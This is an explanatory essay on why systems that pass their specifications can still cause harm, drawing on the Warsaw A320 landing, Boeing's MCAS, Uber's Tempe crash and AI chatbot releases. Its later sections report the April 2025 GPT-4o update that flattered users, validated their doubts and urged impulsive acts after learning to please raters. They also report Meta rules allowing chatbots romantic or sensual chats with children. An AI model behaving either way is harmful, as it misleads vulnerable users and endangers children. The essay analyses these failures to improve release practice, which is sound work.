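# When engineers should raise deployment concerns about a system that meets its technical specification

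## What can a written specification leave out?

A technical specification is a written statement of what a system must do, including the limits it must keep to. Engineers test the system against it before release. A system can pass every test and still hurt people, because its specification omitted something, rested on a false assumption or allowed the harm. An engineer who foresees such harm has no failed test to support the concern. Engineers in aviation, car making and construction have long had to ask what they owe the public in this situation and whom they should tell first, and AI companies now face the same questions.

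On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain. Its control logic locked two braking devices until sensors in the landing gear registered a landing, to prevent them from deploying in flight. The lock worked as its designers intended, but the right-hand wheels touched first, and another nine seconds passed before the left leg took enough weight to release it. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots (about 133 km/h) and hit an embankment, and two of the 70 people on board died. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) states that the aircraft was serviceable and its papers were valid.

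Release criteria are the tests and thresholds a system must pass before it goes into use, and they may cover less than the specification. Compliance means meeting a written specification, standard, regulation or company rule, so the term is unclear until one says which. Verification is checking that a system meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specified system does what people need where they will use it. A deployment concern is a reason to think that putting a system into use, or keeping it in use, will cause harm.

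Verification and validation produce different sorts of evidence. The computer scientist Steve Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, points out that checking a program against a precise specification can be fully objective and can often be automated. Validation always involves judgement, since two competent people may disagree about what is true of the world. Most deployment concerns about a system that meets its specification are validation concerns, so an engineer who raises one is likely to be arguing from judgement against colleagues who have test results.

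### How a system can meet its specification and fail its purpose

In the 1990s, Michael Jackson, a British software consultant, and Pamela Zave, a researcher at AT&T, developed an exact account of what a written specification can leave out. Their work belongs to requirements engineering, the part of software engineering concerned with working out what a system is for.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, places requirements outside the machine. The customer for a lift wants the car to come when someone presses a button, and can say so without mentioning a computer. The computer can only switch a motor on and off and read a sensor at each floor. Jackson calls the events and states that belong to both the machine and its surroundings "shared phenomena", and a specification may refer only to those. Meeting the customer's requirement also depends on facts about the lift, such as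 that the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds of the motor coming on and coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops.

Let R be the requirement, S the specification, and W the domain assumptions, which are the beliefs about users or surroundings on which the specification relies. (Jackson writes E, for environment, where others write W.) The designer needs this to hold:

W, S ⊢ R

R follows from W and S together. Jackson adds that R must be deducible "with no further knowledge of the environment", so W must include every fact the designer relies on. In *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) teach the relation to software students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

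Verification checks only the specification, S. If an assumption about the environment, W, is false, the machine still satisfies S and the deduction still looks valid on paper, but nothing guarantees the requirements, R. Describing "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", the 1997 paper in which she and Jackson set out this framework, Zave says that requirements are about the environment and nothing else.

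### The Warsaw landing, simplified and real

Easterbrook retells an example of Jackson's about reverse thrust, the redirecting of engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing. Slightly tidied, it runs:

- R: reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and at no other time.
- S: the software enables reverse thrust if and only if the wheel sensors are sending pulses.
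- W1: the sensors send pulses if and only if the wheels are turning.
- W2: the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway.

R follows from the other three by substitution. But if the aircraft touches down lightly on a wet runway, so that the tyres slide on a film of water and the wheels do not spin up, W2 is false. S is still true, and the pilot has no reverse thrust. A tester could try the software with and without pulses in every mode of flight and never find a fault, because the software has none. Only half of R has failed. The other half, which keeps reverse thrust off in the air and guards against the more obvious catastrophe, still holds.

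The real A320 had three braking devices with three different rules, which the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw set out:

| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, which took at least 6,300 kg on each, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
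| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | Wheel speed on both main legs above 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculated |

The rule for reverse thrust thus did not depend on wheel rotation. It assumed that an aircraft which has landed presses firmly on both legs, and that assumption failed. Jackson's version describes the structure of the failure correctly but names the wrong sensor. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and the pilots had added about 20 knots of speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They had also banked to the right to counter a crosswind. At that speed the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, and the left leg registered at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers then began to work, and the wheel brakes followed about four seconds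 later. Water mattered mainly because it weakened the braking, and three of the four main tyres were badly worn.

Whether R failed at all in those nine seconds depends on what "on the runway" means. The crew believed that both legs were down, but the logic required weight on both, and only one had it. For such terms, Jackson recommends a designation, an explicit rule for recognising what a word names, written down before anything else relies on that word. Pilots did not have an exact text either. When the computer scientist Peter Ladkin (1995) rewrote the flight manual's account of the brakes in a formal notation, in *Analysis of a Technical Description of the Airbus A320 Braking System*, he had to fill gaps in it as well as translate it.

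The commission mainly blamed the crew's decisions rather than the logic, because they landed with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, although their instruments displayed it, when they could still have climbed away for another attempt. It added that design features had limited the use of the brakes and that the crew could not override the lock in an emergency. Judging by the commission's figures, these design limits seem to have mattered. At the deceleration it achieved, the aircraft needed about 310 metres more than it had, and it had covered about 755 metres while the lock was on.

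### Kinds of gap

The formula helps sort what can go wrong. The requirements (R) may be incomplete. The assumptions about the world (W) may be false from the start or become false later. A term in the specification (S) may refer to the wrong thing. Finally, R and S may be exactly as intended and still permit the harm.

- A requirement is missing. ISO (2022), the international standards body, gives the example of an uncommon road sign that nobody included in a car's specification, so that the car cannot handle it.
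- A domain assumption is false. In van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, the running example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that the driver wants to pull away. Starting the air conditioner also speeds up the engine. Assumptions about people belong here as well, such as Boeing's about how quickly pilots would react to a fault on the 737 MAX.
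- A measure stands in badly for the goal. Before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Jackson notes, a panel light was supposed to show whether a valve was shut. It actually showed whether current was reaching the electromagnet that moved the valve, and the valve was open.
- The use, or what people know, has changed since the authors wrote the text. Easterbrook describes a password system that works in an office and fails in a care home, where residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. Installing a system can itself cause the change, since people alter their habits around it, and for that reason Jackson wants W to describe the world as it will be afterwards.
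- The specification permits the harm. A carmaker may derive from traffic statistics that one accident per so many kilometres is a reasonable risk. A car that crashes at exactly that rate meets its specification.

These gaps overlap (turning wheels were both a false assumption and a poor measure), but their differences affect how an engineer can argue. One good counterexample may be enough to refute a false assumption. If the specification permits the harm, more data about the system will not settle much, because the disagreement is about how much harm is acceptable and who bears it.

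A specification may also include a requirement that no release test covers. The system may then violate it without anyone having checked, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. This is probably the easiest kind of concern to argue, since the engineer can point to a requirement the organisation has already agreed to.

### Reliability, safety and hazards without a fault

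Much of engineering practice aims at reliability, meaning that parts keep doing what their specifications require. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011), a safety engineer at MIT, disputes the common inference that if no component fails, no accident will happen. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her view that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". It is not sufficient because a part can do a dangerous thing every time, exactly as specified. Nor is it necessary, since a part can fail often and harmlessly, like a lift that stops and holds its brakes whenever the power flickers. Safety in Leveson's sense is a property of the whole system, including its operators and surroundings, so engineers cannot establish it by checking each component separately.

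Adding protective parts does not always help. *Beyond Normal Accidents* traces some accidents to the safety device itself, including the 1966 near meltdown of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, which began with a piece of zirconium that the builders had installed inside the reactor.

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality*, is a road vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system's intended function is unsafe. Its first full edition dates from June 2022. An older series, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a software bug, and ISO states in the newer standard that this series assumes the intended function is safe. The hazards ISO 21448 covers come from an insufficient specification or a technical limit, such as the range of a sensor. Either can lie dormant until a triggering condition activates it. In one of the standard's examples,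 an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver falling asleep while a hands-free system that needs supervision is steering.

The standard divides the situations a car may meet into four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developers | Area 1 | Area 2 |
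| Unknown to the developers | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. For Area 2, they can test each situation directly, then change the design or restrict where the function operates. Area 3 is harder because nobody can write a test for a situation that nobody has thought of. Developers instead rely on long drives and simulation, hoping to encounter such situations, and they keep monitoring cars after sale.

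Engineers also need to decide when to stop testing. An acceptance criterion is the risk they will tolerate, and a validation target is the evidence they will accept that they have met it, such as a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. Suppose the criterion is one accident per X kilometres. If accidents occur at random and at a constant rate, about 3X kilometres without one gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, because e⁻³ is roughly 0.05. But the inference works only if the test roads resemble the roads that customers use. That is another domain assumption, and more driving on the same test roads can't check it.

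ISO says these hazards matter particularly in machine learning. *Gathering Requirements*, from a Carnegie Mellon University course on putting machine learning into production, starts from Jackson's distinction between the world and the machine. With a learned component, the difficulty begins with the specification (S) itself. Nobody can define in pixels what a pedestrian looks like, so developers often use a score on a set of test images instead. The safety argument then depends mostly on the belief that those images resemble the street.

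### Why a gap does not prove negligence

Even a careful specification will have gaps because, as Jackson argues, any general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions. Easterbrook imagines mice that stow away in an aircraft's wheel bays and exercise on the wheels during the flight, which would break W2 in the opposite direction. Designers cannot guard against everything someone could imagine, and Easterbrook accepts that for many systems, perfecting the specification would not be worth it. He recommends assessing how much risk each exception carries, then deciding whether to change the text.

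An engineer who finds a gap needs further facts to establish negligence, chiefly what the designers knew or could readily have found out, and what they did about it given how bad the harm could be. ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which leaves room for dispute. People can also act on a gap that does not amount to negligence. The Warsaw commission accused no designer of breaking a rule, but it still asked Airbus to analyse whether crews could have an emergency way to deploy the spoilers and reversers when the logic's conditions were not met.

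## How have certified or approved machines caused harm while working as designed?

For two later disasters, investigators had records of what people inside the companies wrote beforehand, which the Warsaw commission's account lacks. These records show who had noticed a problem and what happened to the concern. The Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017, crashed twice within five months and killed 346 people. In March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was crossing the road.

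### What MCAS did on the Boeing 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) is the fullest account of the aircraft's development. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation. Republican staff took no part, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. The report's judgements of Boeing's motives therefore come from one party, but it quotes Boeing's own emails and test records.

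In 2011 Airbus was offering a more fuel-efficient A320, and Boeing decided to put larger engines on the 737 because it believed it had no time to design a new aircraft. The 737 sits low to the ground, so Boeing mounted the engines further forward and higher on the wings. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Adding thrust could now pitch the nose up further, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift. During a high-speed turn that the FAA requires in testing, pilots also felt the control column slacken where the rules require a smooth force.

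Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, but they did not solve the problem. It then added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, partly to make the aircraft comply with an FAA regulation. When a sensor registered a high angle of attack, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight. These sensors stick out of the fuselage, where birds and boarding bridges can hit them, and CNN counted at least 216 reports since 2004 of sensors that had failed or needed repair, replacement or adjustment. Boeing had already built a version of MCAS with more safeguards for a military tanker, the KC-46. That version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and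 pilots could stop it by pulling back on the stick. On the MAX, MCAS could activate repeatedly until the pilots used two switches to cut electrical power to the stabiliser.

In the original MAX design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and in manoeuvres rare in passenger flights, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016 test pilots found that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at lower speeds. To correct this, Boeing redesigned MCAS to act at those speeds too and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved the change on the morning of 30 March. About three hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, saying that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA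 official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

On both accident flights a sensor gave a falsely high reading, and MCAS responded as designed. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019. A different crew had faced the same fault in the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed. They landed safely because a third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out what was happening and told them to use the switches. Their captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log.

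### The ten-second result

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already knew, and would deal with it within four seconds. FAA guidance contained a similar assumption about reaction times, but an international panel of aviation authorities that reviewed the certification after the crashes found no studies to support that guidance. A false sensor reading that activates MCAS also triggers several alarms that an ordinary runaway stabiliser does not, and federal accident investigators found that Boeing had never evaluated how pilots would cope with all of them together.

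Boeing had early evidence against the assumption that pilots would react in time. On 1 November 2012 one of its engineers emailed two test pilots about simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a turn. One pilot, with a colleague's help, had reacted in about four seconds. The other had taken more than ten seconds to reach the switches and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure likely to kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked whether Boeing should rate the failure as hazardous, one level down, and design MCAS to that standard, or "step up to catastrophic" on the assumption that some pilots would not react in time.

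FAA guidance for smaller aeroplanes, quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, rules out designs in which one failed component can cause a catastrophe. Boeing kept the lower rating for MCAS, so it did not have to give the system a second sensor.

Between July 2015 and June 2018, Boeing issued six versions of an internal document on MCAS. Each recorded, in nearly the same words, that a response slower than ten seconds had proved catastrophic. At least four "authorised representatives", Boeing employees who do certification work on the FAA's behalf, prepared, reviewed, approved or received these documents. No rule specifically required anyone to share them with the FAA, and Boeing told the committee that it could find no record of anyone doing so.

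### The engineers' questions of 2015 and 2016

On 17 December 2015, an engineer who was also an authorised representative emailed colleagues to ask whether they were "vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures with the MCAS implementation" or whether the software made some check, but Boeing kept the single sensor.

The same engineer raised another concern after the redesign. On 13 June 2016 a test pilot flying a slow manoeuvre found that MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments to the stabiliser. The engineer saw in the flight data that the aircraft was oscillating and recommended using Boeing's defect-tracking process, and a test pilot logged the problem. Over the following days several people discussed it by email:

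- On 15 June someone asked what would happen if the angle-of-attack data were faulty. A colleague answered that in that case MCAS "shuts down immediately", which was wrong.
- On 16 June another engineer asked about the repeated activations: "Is this considered a safety or cert[ification] issue?"
- On 20 June a colleague replied that it was about certification. The colleague did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning with the stabiliser far out of position.

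A meeting on 22 June closed the matter. The remedy was to raise the angle at which MCAS would start to act. The minutes call this an "easy fix" and record "[n]o real requirement violation" and no need for further flight tests. They also show that the group discussed a sensor failing high and setting off MCAS, so those present can hardly have believed that MCAS would shut itself down. The group decided against a redesign because other systems would also react to the same failure, including the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and MCAS was "small in comparison". In the accidents, those other reactions made it harder for the pilots to tell what was moving the nose.

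Boeing defended the decision in writing to the committee, saying that its technical experts and pilots had together concluded that a crew could manage repeated activation with well-understood techniques. In a presentation to the FAA after the first crash, Boeing had said that its engineers and test pilots considered repeated activation no worse than a single activation. The reasoning was in an email and never entered the formal certification records.

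This information does not seem to have reached more senior people either. Teal told committee staff that when he approved MCAS, he did not know that it relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

### Compliant with what?

Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The FAA's own draft review, written after the Lion Air crash, found gaps in what Boeing had told the agency but no "noncompliances". The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, told CBS News that the problem was that "it was compliant and people died."

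The committee found that MCAS violated two of Boeing's own internal requirements in both crashes. One was that "MCAS shall not have any objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane," and the other was that it must not interfere with recovery from a dive. John Hamilton, then chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division, testified that when the pilots did not counteract MCAS "as we assumed" they would, it put the aircraft into a dive they could not recover from.

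The MAX satisfied the regulator and passed Boeing's tests, but it violated its specification in service when a sensor failed and the pilots did not react as Boeing expected. So it is slightly wrong to say that the aircraft met its specification. An engineer in 2016 could have pointed to either of Boeing's internal requirements and asked which test showed that MCAS met it with a failed sensor.

Even Boeing's compliance with the regulations is open to argument. Under one federal rule, a manufacturer's safety analysis must consider the warnings a crew will receive and the action they must take. The accident investigators cited that rule when they criticised Boeing for not studying the alarms in combination. Compliance depended on the assumption about pilots, which nobody had properly tested.

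Boeing and the committee also disagree about how open Boeing was about MCAS. In June 2013 Boeing staff recorded a worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and planned to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim. Boeing had a commercial reason to prefer this description, because it was promising airlines that 737 pilots could move to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing staff also reported commercial pressure in a 2016 survey. In a letter of September 2020 Boeing replied that it had repeatedly told the FAA about MCAS, by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepts that Boeing did so in some documents, and says it is difficult to know whether the omissions were deceptive or merely poor judgement.

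When the report came out, Boeing said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes. The company had already acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong, according to CBS News. The FAA said it looked forward to working with the committee on the improvements the report identified.

### What Uber's software did in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit, dry road in Tempe, Arizona, at a place with no crosswalk, when a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h). The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and had logged no sensor or system failure on the trip.

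| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
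| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past movements and from a goal typical of its class. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded its past movements and started again. It also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere it could still infer a crossing from a person's motion, but only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian. Herzberg walked steadily towards the car's lane for several seconds, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it discarded her past movements each time it reclassified her.

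The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the collision. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second in an emergency, because Uber was concerned that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay was meant to give the software time to check that the hazard was real and the human operator time to take over, but nothing alerted the operator when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision without decelerating faster than 7 metres per second squared, roughly three-quarters of what the tyres could manage on that road. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently.

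Without the delay, the car still could not have stopped in time, but braking at the limit from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed to about 20 mph. This is a rough calculation that ignores a separate limit Uber had set on how quickly braking could build up. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in an experimental system prone to false alarms. It objected to combining the delay with a rule against braking hard to reduce the severity of a crash, after Uber had also removed other protections.

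Uber switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way of ranking competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car, which allowed it to run more cars.

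That left one operator, who was streaming a television show on a phone and looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to begin avoiding the crash. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. As contributing factors, it listed Uber's weak risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight. It also cited extensive research showing that people are very poor at watching automated systems for failures, and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber's inward-facing cameras would have revealed the problem, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

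### What Arizona required

Nobody had certified Uber's car. A 2015 executive order by Arizona's governor let companies test automated vehicles without applying for permission. It required only that someone, inside the vehicle or elsewhere, could direct its movement if necessary. A new order took effect on 1 March 2018, less than three weeks before the crash. It required companies testing cars with nobody inside to send the state a written statement about safety and insurance, although the state had no process for checking it. Uber's cars had an operator inside, so the company had to follow existing traffic and vehicle law and filed no statement.

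The federal road safety regulator set no mandatory standard for automated driving systems and did not require companies to complete its safety self-assessment. A company could therefore comply with every rule specific to testing these systems in Arizona without showing anyone that its software could recognise a pedestrian.

### Robbie Miller's email

On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's testing operations, emailed seven executives and lawyers, including Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software. Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because the operator or the technology had performed poorly. *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster* (The Information, 2018) made the email public that December.

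The BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident* quotes Miller as writing that a car "was damaged nearly every other day in February". One car had driven along the pavement for several metres. Another avoided a collision only because the driver in the next lane swerved. Miller complained that senior managers left the logs of such incidents unread for days or weeks. Operators had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. As a remedy, Miller proposed putting the second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

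Gizmodo reported that Miller was about to leave for another job. Accounts differ on whether anyone answered. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash* repeats a Daily Mail claim that none of the executives did. Uber responded publicly in December that the whole team was focused on returning to the road "safely and responsibly".

Miller's figures are hard to reconcile with Uber's records. In those records, the NTSB found 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller's claim of damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone. The counts may differ because the records leave out damage that occurred while a person was driving. Anyone who received the email could have asked for the logs to find out whether this explained the difference.

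### Which warnings stood out at the time?

The main flaw in Boeing's specification was a false assumption about how quickly pilots would understand what MCAS was doing. Uber's specification lacked a requirement because the designers had made too little allowance for people who cross between junctions. It also relied on the false assumption that a lone operator would stay alert, and it permitted some harm outright by ruling out hard braking when a crash was certain.

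The Boeing emails are easy to overrate because committee staff picked them out of about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA and others, knowing how the aircraft had crashed. Engineers on a new aircraft ask many questions, and an engineer's email asking whether a system checks its sensor would look like routine design work if nothing had gone wrong afterwards. The ten-second result is also less striking than it appears. Leverkuhn told the committee that he generally understood slow reactions to certain faults to be potentially catastrophic, and this is presumably true of many faults that Boeing handled properly.

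The failure to ask for a simulator session in June 2016 is harder to excuse. By then MCAS could move the stabiliser much further, a test pilot had struggled against it, and one engineer had made a claim to another about faulty sensors that a session could have disproved. An engineer could have asked for one, with a false reading and all the alarms sounding, without foreseeing a crash. The engineer who had asked about the single sensor in 2015 had also spotted the oscillation, and so was in a good position to press for it. As an authorised representative, that engineer was supposed to serve the FAA and the flying public, not Boeing's commercial interests. But the questions went to colleagues, whose answers ended the discussion.

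Uber could have identified the missing requirement before the crash. The company trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course, and operators told investigators that they met real ones while testing. Its cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. People in operations therefore knew to expect jaywalkers, but the software's design did not account for them.

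Miller's email stood out more than anything in the Boeing records. It gave rates, named incidents and went to people who could stop the testing. Five days was too short to rewrite the software, but Miller's proposal did not depend on knowing how the software would fail, and Uber had run its cars with two people until a few months earlier. When Uber resumed testing on public roads that December, it put two people in every car again. It had also changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time.

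## How have AI systems caused harm after passing their checks?

Engineers at Boeing wrote the rule that determined when MCAS would act, and engineers at Uber wrote the one-second delay. Chatbot developers train a model towards the behaviour they want rather than writing a rule for each thing it might say, then look at a sample of its behaviour and decide whether it is good enough. A chatbot's written specification can therefore cover far more than the tests do.

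### How OpenAI checks a release

OpenAI published an unusually full description of its release process in May 2025, after an update to ChatGPT went wrong. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Nathan Lambert (2025) expected the description to become a standard reference on how leading AI companies make release decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains a pre-trained model on examples of ideal responses, then applies reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Different signals reflect whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's written specification for how its models should behave. The model learns to follow the Model Spec only as far as the signals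 reward it for doing so.

A candidate model then goes through four kinds of check:

- In offline evaluations, OpenAI runs the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model.
- Experienced staff talk to the model at length, which OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". They know the Model Spec well and judge whether the model feels right.
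- Safety evaluations can block a launch. In spring 2025 they dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might do with the model, along with its answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- In an A/B test, a small share of users get the new model. OpenAI compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they use the product.

OpenAI also tested for deception and for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, but it used those results more to track progress than to stop a release. Models that might be more capable than any before them get extra tests, such as whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. None of the tests that can block a release is well suited to catching a model that flatters a lonely or unstable user, because that user means no harm.

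### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was the main model behind ChatGPT at the time, and OpenAI had already updated its personality and helpfulness several times. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

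OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so a model that learns from their ratings can learn to agree. ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts, and Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

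The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just begun rewarding in training. A model that had learned to please users would do well on a test of whether it pleased them, so the result added little independent evidence that the model's behaviour was sound.

The only warning about the GPT-4o update came from expert testers, and it was vague. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for a while, but nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh what it calls "the subjective flags of the expert testers" against good results everywhere else, and it chose to launch the update.

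OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT‑4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem with the model, which was validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

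Lambert has some sympathy with the decision because odd models are common, their oddness is hard to describe, and researchers have learned to trust what they can measure. Some well-respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only when users complained. Lambert thinks the flattery was a mistake, partly because people who train model behaviour at several companies said they were not thinking about keeping users engaged. One would expect them to say that either way, but OpenAI's account of the reward signals explains the behaviour well enough without bad intent.

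OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before deciding whether to launch. Its Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no release test covered that passage. A tester who felt vaguely uneasy could have found this gap by asking which test did. OpenAI had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not part of the release process. A few dozen prompts in which a user proposes something foolish would probably have exposed the problem within a day or two.

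### What happened to users, and to OpenAI's promise

The update was live for only a few days and can't be blamed for everything that happened to ChatGPT users that year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that Altman and other OpenAI leaders began receiving strange emails in March 2025, a month before the update. The emails came from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

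By then, OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT had analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and had followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though people who are already struggling may use a chatbot more. The researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to three employees, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later, after reports of severe effects on some users. The criticism of the study may have been fair, but a reminder to take a break is a simple precaution and needs much less evidence than a redesign would.

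After the rollback, OpenAI promised that problems with deception, reliability or personality would block a release until they were resolved. It also promised to act on testers' judgement "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It said it would add tests for sycophancy and might let volunteers try some models before release.

There is some later evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the same MIT lab found a newer model significantly better in conversations that simulated mental health crises, although it still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. This suggests that OpenAI improved its training and perhaps its tests. It doesn't show whether OpenAI has ever stopped a launch with good scores because testers had doubts, which was the harder part of the promise. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI could withhold a release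 for this reason without leaving any public trace.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

The written rules for GPT-4o were better than the tests, but at Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the written rules themselves allowed the harm.

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document it had obtained, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters story published by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. They prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. A contractor who checked a chatbot's romantic reply to a child against these standards would have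 had to approve the reply.

According to the 200-page document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it. They may not all have read and endorsed every example, but someone had considered the case closely enough to write down which remarks to a child were acceptable and which were not.

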